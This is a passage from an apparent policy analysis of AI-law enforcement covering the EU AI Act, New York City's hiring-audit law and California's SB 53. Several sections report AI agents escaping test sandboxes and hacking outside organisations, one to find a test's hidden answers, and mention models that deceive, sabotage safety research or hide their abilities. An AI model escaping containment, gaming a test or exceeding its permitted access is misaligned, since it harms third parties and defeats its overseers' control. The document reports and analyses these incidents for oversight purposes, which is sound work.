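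Staffing is harder to measure. The Act requires national authorities to have enough money, technical resources and people, but no EU-wide count of their staff appears to be public. An agency that already supervises telecoms or medicines may have taken on AI without getting any more inspectors. Staff shortages limit even the established data protection authorities.

Governments did better at naming a third group of bodies, those that protect fundamental rights, and all 27 had done so by June 2026. Most are existing ombudsmen, equality bodies and data protection authorities, which gain a right to see documents but no general power to enforce the Act. Governments seem to find it much easier to name an existing body than to pass a law that creates powers and decides which ministry controls them.

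The European Commission can take a government that misses a deadline to court through an infringement procedure, and its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page warned that it might do so. How quickly it has acted under other laws varies widely. Agence Europe reported that in 2024 the Commission sent formal notices to six countries about two months after they should have appointed coordinators for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The agency also counted 18 countries that received notices over the Data Governance Act, a law on data sharing. But four countries that should have named authorities under the EU's deforestation law by December 2023 received their notices only in November 2026, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). The AI Act's deadline passed 16 months ago. No notice over it has come to light, though confirming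 that would require checking the Commission's register of infringement decisions.

### No known case on the original bans

The bans have the Act's highest maximum fines and its earliest start date, so on paper they are its top priority. No formal action under them appears in Marcelin's note for the European Parliament's research service, the Future of Life Institute's country overview, the Commission's announcement of August 2026 or the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary from the same month. None of these is a register of cases, so a small national decision could easily be missing from them, though a large fine on a well-known company probably would not be.

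The short period of enforcement explains much of this. The bans applied from February 2025, and penalties became available that August, when countries were also supposed to have authorities in place. But the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) dates the start of the bans' enforcement to 2 August 2026, the same day the Act's chapter on market surveillance, which includes the right to complain, began to apply. For their first 18 months, the bans were binding law with almost no means of enforcing them. Four months have passed since enforcement began, and even the Garante, one of the quicker data protection authorities, took about 19 months to fine OpenAI.

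Regulators can also use the GDPR against some of the conduct that the AI Act bans. The AI Act bans facial recognition databases built by indiscriminately copying photographs from the internet, and regulators had already fined Clearview under the GDPR for such a database. A privacy regulator that finds a banned practice may prefer the GDPR because it knows that law better, and the case would then count as GDPR enforcement.

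Complaints could change the AI Act's enforcement record, since they start so many GDPR cases. The AI Office has opened an online complaint tool, but it only covers complaints about providers the office supervises. A Belgian company might, for example, buy software from a small vendor to detect its employees' emotions at work, which the Act prohibits outside medical and safety uses. The AI Office would normally have no jurisdiction, and in June 2026 Belgium had no market surveillance authority to take an employee's complaint. The employee could still go to Belgium's data protection authority, which would judge the software under the GDPR.

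The European Commission acknowledged at the start that enforcement would depend on countries properly appointing and funding their authorities. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's own enforcement. The Omnibus promises the AI Office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget process.

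### Priority or readiness

The EU delayed its high-risk rules, which cover everyday uses of AI in hiring, lending, schools and public services, but kept the date for its rules on the most capable models. The model rules were closer to ready. They need one regulator, which already existed, and providers can rely on a code of practice until standards arrive. The high-risk rules need standards for many kinds of product and authorities in 27 countries. The delay alone therefore doesn't show that legislators care more about catastrophic risk, because they might have chosen these dates even if they cared equally about both kinds of risk.

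The fundamental rights impact assessment shows legislators' priorities more clearly than the technical requirements do, because it depends much less on standards. An organisation has to describe how it will use a system, whom the system could harm and who will oversee it. Legislators could have kept the August 2026 date for this duty and postponed only the technical requirements. They postponed both, which suggests that they didn't think it was urgent for organisations to write down these risks before using the systems.

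The new dates are fixed, whether or not standards are ready. If standards and authorities are in place by December 2027 and legislators postpone the rules again, lack of readiness will no longer be a plausible explanation.

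## The AI Office's first actions on systemic risk

The Digital Omnibus left the AI Act's systemic-risk duties on their original timetable, and on 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce them. These duties are the EU's main catastrophic-risk provisions, so the Office's first four months are the most direct evidence so far of how regulators treat such rules. By early December, the Office had twice sent formal requests for information to developers of the most capable models. It had not announced any fine or binding order.

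### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 covers only the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission starts with training compute, the number of basic calculations used to train a model. A model that generates language, or turns text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations, although the Commission's *General FAQ* says this isn't an absolute rule. At 10²⁵, a hundred times as many, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and the Commission may classify it as posing systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

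A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

Such a model would fall just inside the presumption.

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets broad duties to evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep models secure. Evaluations must follow standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and developers must document their adversarial testing. They must assess risks that may arise from a model's development, release or use. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but there is no fixed deadline like the GDPR's. They must also secure the physical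 infrastructure a model runs on.

A systemic risk must come from a model's high-impact capabilities and be able to spread widely, so an ordinary fault in one product doesn't qualify. Commission guidance names four such risks: help with biological attacks, loss of control over a model, offensive hacking and large-scale manipulation (The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*). The Commission's August 2026 summary adds chemical, radiological and nuclear incidents and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

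Until technical standards exist, developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with a chapter on safety and security. Those that don't must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes several of the Code's commitments. Companies that sign it agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continue developing, releasing or using the model only if they find the risks acceptable. They also write a Model Report for the AI Office describing how they have used the model, including any use in building or testing other models. The Code treats an ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. The fear is that models designing their own successors could improve faster than people can check them.

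The company writes the document and the regulator decides whether it is good enough, as with a GDPR impact assessment. The Spanish authority could fault Aena's assessment by comparing facial recognition with an ordinary boarding pass, but the AI Office has no such everyday benchmark for how securely a developer must contain an AI agent during a test.

### Powers since August 2026

The AI Office has four main powers over these developers. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) matches them to articles of the Act.

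| Power | Article | Publicly known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 | August and October 2026 |
| Evaluate a model and obtain access to it | 92 | None |
| Require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | None |
| Fine a provider up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | 101 | None |

If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and a company that still doesn't answer risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

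National authorities can also ask the Office to act, companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about that model's provider, and a scientific panel can alert the Office to systemic risks (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*). The Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers as well. That channel may matter more for Article 55 than for most duties, because employees may be the only people outside management who know that a developer skipped a safety test.

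### The August requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes a document titled "Simple request for information" that was more complicated than its title suggested. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then, but the Office now expected providers to have checked which rules applied to them, prepared their documentation, and signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about Article 55.

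Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission was asking developers of the "most advanced" models how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. It also asked how they monitor the use of a model after release. She didn't name the companies, but said that not every provider had received the request because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. A developer may therefore have avoided a formal request by cooperating earlier, so the choice of recipients doesn't show which models worried the Office most.

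The questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had failed to publish the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the recipients of that week's requests were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Anyone can check whether a company has published its summary, so a missing one is easy to find, much like the missing privacy notices that have led to GDPR fines. The larger number of recipients doesn't mean that copyright is a higher priority, because the copyright rules apply to all general-purpose models, while Article 55 applies to only a few.

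In its August safety questions, the AI Office asked several developers about the same hidden practices at the same time, as American bank examiners do in a horizontal review. One question was about how companies guard their models against theft, which outsiders cannot easily see, and no complaint is known to have prompted it. The best-known GDPR cases on risk assessment and AI, by contrast, began with complaints, press reports or products that people could see.

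The requests are harder to interpret because they went out a few weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed serious incidents, and the Office may have written or sharpened some questions in response. In August Virkkunen emphasised theft, outside evaluation and monitoring, which a regulator might well have chosen without those incidents. By October she was describing the first topic as security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). That is much closer to what had gone wrong during the summer.

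### The summer incidents and the October requests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent powered by two of its models had left a restricted test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agent was looking for the hidden answers to its test. Anthropic later said that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told The Next Web "we got lucky this time" about the OpenAI incident, which she called a warning about two of the four systemic risks, loss of control and offensive hacking.

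The AI Office had little detection work to do because the companies disclosed the incidents themselves, although OpenAI could hardly have kept its incident secret for long. Hugging Face's co-founder said he had initially suspected a leading AI lab because the attack was so sophisticated, so Hugging Face evidently knew about the break-in before it knew who was responsible. Outsiders might not have noticed an incident confined to a developer's own computers.

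Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Euractiv reported that OpenAI also notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. Both can be true, because companies report incidents to the AI Office, not to members of parliament. If OpenAI did report under Article 55, that would be an early sign that the reporting duty works, at least for an incident that was going to become public anyway.

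On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss of control. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel's 60 independent experts also discussed whether people can still monitor what models do and whether models could improve themselves. Five days later Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

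The Commission confirmed those requests in November. It had asked the companies about every case in which a model breached containment, whether any of these cases affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security practices (European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). Members of the scientific panel contributed questions. By asking about every breach, the Office could learn of incidents the companies had never made public. Borak also lists Meta among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents, but the Commission's statement mentions only OpenAI and Anthropic.

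The AI Office's rejection of the voluntary documents is a good sign for enforcement. The office turned to a power backed by fines once it found the voluntary answers inadequate, whereas Ireland's data protection regulator has often relied on voluntary talks.

### Reports of formal proceedings

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Its position was the same on 6 December. The Commission's November statement refers to the AI Office's "first enforcement actions", but the only steps it has made public are requests for information.

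By then, more than four months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. Italy's data protection authority had taken only ten days to restrict ChatGPT. Some delay is understandable, because the AI Office had no formal powers until August and its questions about containment are more technical than whether a website has a privacy notice. But the Commission can already require a provider to reduce a risk, and if it thought agents might escape again, waiting for a complete file would be hard to justify. It may have been satisfied with the companies' changes or doubted its legal position, but its public statements don't make clear which.

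These cases show that the Office is willing to use the catastrophic-risk provisions early, but not that it would have found the same weaknesses by itself. They could also discourage openness, since the two companies now facing possible fines are the ones that described their incidents in public. A company that conceals an incident can also be fined, but only if the concealment is discovered.

### Does the Act cover tests before release?

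Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to tests of unreleased models.

The argument against the Commission starts with Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development on models before providers place them on the market or put them into service. Article 3(63) also leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before release out of the definition of a general-purpose model. Article 55 binds only providers of general-purpose models, so a developer would have no duties under it for a model it was still testing. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, reads Articles 2(8) and 3(63) this way. Article 2(1), which sets the scope of the Act, also refers only to "placing on the market" when it mentions general-purpose models. Osborne Clarke's *AI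 Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this summer's amendments kept that wording.

The Commission can reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would add very little if the duties started only at release. The Commission's guidelines therefore apply a provider's duties from the start of the main training run. Loss of control can also happen in a laboratory, so a duty that began at release would sometimes come too late.

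That argument has weak points. Guidelines and a voluntary code can interpret the Act but cannot extend it, and the EU's courts have the final word. A developer could also argue that "development" refers to further work on a model after its release, or to dangers that arise in training but need assessing only before the product goes on sale.

Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines a position between these two. Companies often use a model internally before releasing it. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before its public release. Pistillo argues that the Act can apply from this first internal use, unless the company developed and uses the model only for scientific research. The Commission's explanation of recital 97, a passage in the Act's introduction, lends support to this view. Under it, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider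 builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not for models with systemic risk (European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024)). Pistillo nevertheless accepts that testing before any internal use arguably falls outside the Act.

Suppose a developer starts training a model in January, tests it in April, gives it to its own engineers in May and releases it in September. During the April test, the model escapes.

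| Reading of the Act | Article 55 duties begin | Is the April escape covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Only release counts | September | No |
| Internal use also counts | May | Probably not |
| The whole life of the model counts | January | Yes |

The exemption seems to favour the developer when nobody has yet used the model outside a test. It is much weaker for a model already on sale, because testing it no longer happens "prior to" release. That distinction could decide the OpenAI case. One of the two models in the Hugging Face incident was Sol, which The Next Web called OpenAI's flagship. Developers were already comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with rival models on a leaderboard that month, so it had apparently been released. OpenAI might still argue that it was testing a different version, or that the unreleased second model did the damage.

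The Commission could also invoke an exception to the research exemption. According to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, testing in real-world conditions stays within the Act, and an agent that breaks into a real company's systems is acting in the real world. But the developers had meant to run closed tests, and it would be a stretch to call an accidental escape real-world testing.

The Commission may be on safer ground if it examines the company's risk assessment for the models it already sells, rather than the test itself. It would ask whether the assessment accounted for a model's ability to escape and whether the company updated it after the incident. People familiar with the preparations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The October question about what the companies had changed would also help build such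 a case.

OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, before the Commission could fine anyone under Article 101. The duties already applied, but OpenAI could argue that a fine for something that happened in July would be retroactive. If OpenAI's assessment was still inadequate after 2 August, the Commission could fine it for that continuing failure, which could help avoid the retroactivity argument. The annulled GDPR fines on Amazon and OpenAI give the Commission good reason to choose its charge carefully.

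If the courts decide that Article 55 applies only once a model is released, it would not cover a company that uses a dangerous model internally for months. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by expressly requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

### Staff and access to models

In June 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In July The Next Web reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people. This is probably the same unit, and the counts may differ because of vacancies, timing or the exclusion of support staff. In September the New York Times also put the safety unit at about 40, according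 to Uuk.

The figure of 140 is a poor measure of capacity to enforce Article 55, because some of the Office's six units promote AI, such as the one the European Commission lists as "Excellence in AI and Robotics". Lawyers in the regulation and compliance unit presumably help with cases, so the number of people who work on enforcement is somewhere between the two figures.

Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have called for 160 staff by 2030 (AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026)). The call starts from the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit, so 160 would be more than four times as many, though only a seventh more than the whole Office has. AI Founders treats the 36 as the enforcement team for the entire Act, which overlooks the Office's other units and the national authorities.

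Even 40 specialists are few for this work. Ten developers would get four each, while the Federal Reserve has a dedicated team for each large American bank. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources didn't match the scale of its tasks.

Recruitment has been slow too. The post of head of AI safety stayed empty from the Office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025 (Bertuzzi's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, 2025). The Office also had no lead scientific adviser then, but has since appointed one. It competes for specialists with Britain's AI Security Institute, which started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two of the Office's staff moved there in 2025 (Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*).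 The scientific panel adds expertise that the Office would struggle to hire, but most of the panel's members have jobs elsewhere, mainly at universities.

Specialists also need access to the models. Before August the Office depended on developers to offer it. OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, which The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* took as a sign of how dependent European regulators were. Anthropic was slower to offer access to its Mythos model and turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson responded that the AI Office would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). By June Anthropic had offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, but in July the AI Office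 and its outside evaluators were reportedly still having trouble accessing some of the most advanced models.

Article 92 now lets the Commission demand access to a model in order to evaluate it. With its own evaluation, the AI Office could check a developer's account of how the model behaves, which it can't do by sending more questions. No such evaluation has been made public.

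## What audits and outside checks find under AI laws

In December 2025, New York State auditors published a second review of 32 companies that New York City's regulator had checked under a law on hiring software. The city had found one problem, and the auditors found at least 17 potential ones. Such comparisons are rare because enforcement records contain only the breaches that a regulator noticed.

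### New York City's bias audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. It covers software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion. *Null Compliance* (2024), an academic study of the law, describes it as the first in the world to make companies conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer must have an independent auditor test the software every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation that lasted a year could cost almost $550,000.

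The bias audit compares how the software treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Suppose it selects 40 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.75. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the software, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

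Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only if the software is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters give a software score and an interview equal weight can therefore conclude that it needs no audit. Outsiders cannot easily check how much weight the recruiters actually give the score.

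This discretion limited what researchers could learn from an early check of employers' websites. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found bias audits from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such software or decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The study calls this ambiguous silence "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had a strong reason to decide that the law didn't apply to it.

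The city had received no complaints at that point, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. Enforcement depended mainly on complaints, as under the GDPR.

### The state's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, received two complaints about hiring software in those two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

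The auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general helpline. Only 3 of their 12 calls reached the right agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The system didn't record most of the calls as complaints about hiring software. The agency had never checked whether complaints were getting through, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

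Lost calls probably explain only part of the low number of complaints. If one caller in four got through, two recorded complaints would mean about eight attempts, still very few for a city of more than eight million people. A larger obstacle may be that rejected applicants rarely know that software assessed them. The law addresses this by requiring employers to notify candidates, but when an employer omits the notice, candidates lack the information they need to complain.

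The agency had also reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and compared their findings with the city's.

| Reviewer | Companies | Problems found |
|---|---|---|
| City agency | 32 | 1 |
| State auditors | The same 32 | At least 17 potential violations |

If all 17 were real violations, the city had missed at least 16 of them. The 17 possible violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DLA Piper reports that the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. The city had access to the information but failed to recognise the problems.

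The 17 findings are the auditors' judgements, and no court or regulator has confirmed them. Some findings may also concern the same company, so they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

The 32 companies were not typical employers either, because researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified them as companies that published bias audits. The review therefore missed employers that published no audit, which made up more than 95% of the employers in *Null Compliance*. Some of those employers had no duty to publish one, but any that had a duty were probably breaking the law more seriously than a company that published a flawed audit.

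The city agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. Its budget may well explain that reliance, but its lack of evidence means little because few test calls got through and its own review had missed many potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, the agency fully accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, and closer review of bias audits with help from the technology office.

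But the agency declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found, though it left open looking at some of them. Better complaint handling should help applicants who already suspect a breach, but it will do little about employers nobody suspects.

The penalty may therefore deter few employers, even though it is large compared with the likely cost of an audit. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and an employer who skips it risks a full year's penalty of $547,500. By Becker's formula, skipping the audit saves money on average unless the chance of that penalty exceeds about 3.7%. There were two complaints in two years, and the city's own review found only one problem, so an employer could reasonably expect its chance to be much lower.

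### Searching 480 incidents for signs of compliance

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, took a wider but much less precise approach. They searched reports of AI failures, rather than examining companies, for evidence that the organisations involved had taken the steps described in the AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

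Researchers started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 relevant to the oversight of AI systems in use. After they removed scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other unsuitable cases, 480 remained.

An automated process then searched the text and other data on each incident for signs of compliance. It could classify an incident as compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence. The table shows some of the results.

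| Duty | What the coding looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act Article 72: monitor a high-risk system after release | How the incident was detected, and words about monitoring | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| AI Act Article 73: report serious incidents | Severity and signs of a report | No evidence in 82.9% of applicable incidents |
| NIST framework: withdraw a system when needed | Words such as "recall" and "shutdown" | Evidence in 57.5% of incidents |
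| GDPR duties | Words about human oversight, explanations or notification | Undecidable in 92.2% of 219 relevant incidents |

None of the study's 480 cases could have breached Article 72 of the AI Act, despite the study's figure of "77.1% non-compliance" with it. The study dates from May, and the Act's chapter on market surveillance, which includes Article 72, only began to apply on 2 August 2026. Some of the incidents happened years before the Act existed. The article also covers only providers of high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

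Even if the duty had applied, missing evidence would be a poor measure of breaches. Companies seldom publish their monitoring records, and a journalist writing about a wrongful arrest or a biased exam grade may have no reason to mention them. Suppose companies had monitored the system in 50 of 100 incidents, and news reports mentioned the monitoring in 5. A search would find no evidence of monitoring in 95 incidents, although companies had monitored the system in 45 of them.

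News reports can also be wrong. Aena had written impact assessments that were inadequate, but some reports said it had none. A keyword search of those reports would have missed the assessments.

Mumtaz and colleagues treated missing information differently under different laws. They usually coded reports with no sign of monitoring as non-compliant with Article 72, but reports with no sign of GDPR safeguards as having insufficient evidence. Under the GDPR, they coded 9 incidents as non-compliant, 8 as compliant and 202 as impossible to judge. The gap between 77.1% non-compliance under one law and 4.1% under the other therefore reflects the coding more than the organisations' behaviour.

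The study also reports that 99.6% of incidents contain no evidence of an impact assessment, but it doesn't list GDPR Article 35 among the duties it coded or explain what would have counted as evidence. The percentage matches 478 of 480 incidents, so it seems to include the 261 to which the GDPR didn't apply.

In the study's most striking result, the coding found at least partial compliance with Article 72 in 87.5% of incidents that organisations detected through their own monitoring, compared with 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. The researchers warn that only 24 incidents were in the first group and that well-run organisations may both monitor more and comply more. Part of the result also follows from the method. The coding counted how an incident was detected as evidence of monitoring, so an organisation that found its own problem was likely to score well on Article 72 almost by definition.

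Outsiders discovered the other 456 incidents, or 95%. That is also unsurprising, since faults that companies find and fix privately may never appear in a public database. The researchers acknowledge this bias.

The 92.2% figure is the more useful of the study's two main results because the GDPR has applied since 2018 and so, unlike Article 72, was in force for the whole period. In that share of relevant incidents, a search of the public record couldn't establish whether the organisation had met the duties in question. Better software might extract more from the reports, but it couldn't find unpublished documents. A regulator that can demand an organisation's records is much more likely to find out.

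### California's SB 53

California's law on the most advanced AI models, usually called SB 53, makes some of those records public. Since January 2026, it has required AI developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) describes these risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

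The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a company at the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with 3% under Article 101 of the AI Act. Fines for several violations could add up to more, but the maximum for each is very small for a company with billions in revenue.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind the law. Developers have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. Public bodies can then check the companies' claims. So far, outsiders have done most of the visible checking of the frameworks.

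In its first public allegation, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had released its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI treated the model as having a "high" capability for cyberattacks. At that level, the framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

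OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It had concluded from tests and its own experts' assessments that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently.

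OpenAI wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the high cyber level, but treated it as if it did. The company was not as cautious about the model's independence, so the extra safeguards never applied. Outsiders can point out the inconsistency, but they would need OpenAI's test results and an agreed reading of its framework to settle the dispute.

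A second allegation was easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. The company promised to assess each new model for four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign each category a risk tier from one to three, and each tier would require certain precautions.

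Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counted at least three violations. Anyone could check for the tiers in the documents that OpenAI published with each model.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra that framework's highest cyber rating. It said the newer document explained how its existing practices met particular legal requirements. That defence may be reasonable for cyber risk, but it is weaker for loss of control, which the older framework doesn't assess, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI may also have assigned the tiers internally,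 but if so, the public still couldn't see whether it had taken the matching precautions.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, emphasised that companies choose their own rules and only have to follow those. This makes some violations easy to spot, but it could also reward vagueness, because a promise to "take appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to test every model for four risks and publish the results. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the things California still has to decide.

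No penalty under SB 53 appears to be public. In February the attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Its silence after an allegation could mean that it saw no violation, was still investigating or had not looked into it.

### Incidents that California did and didn't learn about

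SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The reports aren't public, and no count of them appears to be available, so outsiders can't tell how many incidents developers have reported, if any.

The duty is also narrow. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that it covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in didn't meet the reporting threshold. OpenAI could leave the incident out of its reports without breaking SB 53, so even a complete count of required reports would have missed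 one of the year's best-known AI failures.

OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against the year before, according to Fortune (2026). An expert told the magazine that tougher rules could also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, learned more by using his general powers. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta says in his complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

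Even the larger number may be incomplete, because a company can report only what it notices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. A 15-day deadline that starts at discovery does little to speed up reports from a company with poor monitoring.

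OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the July attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the complaint's allegations.

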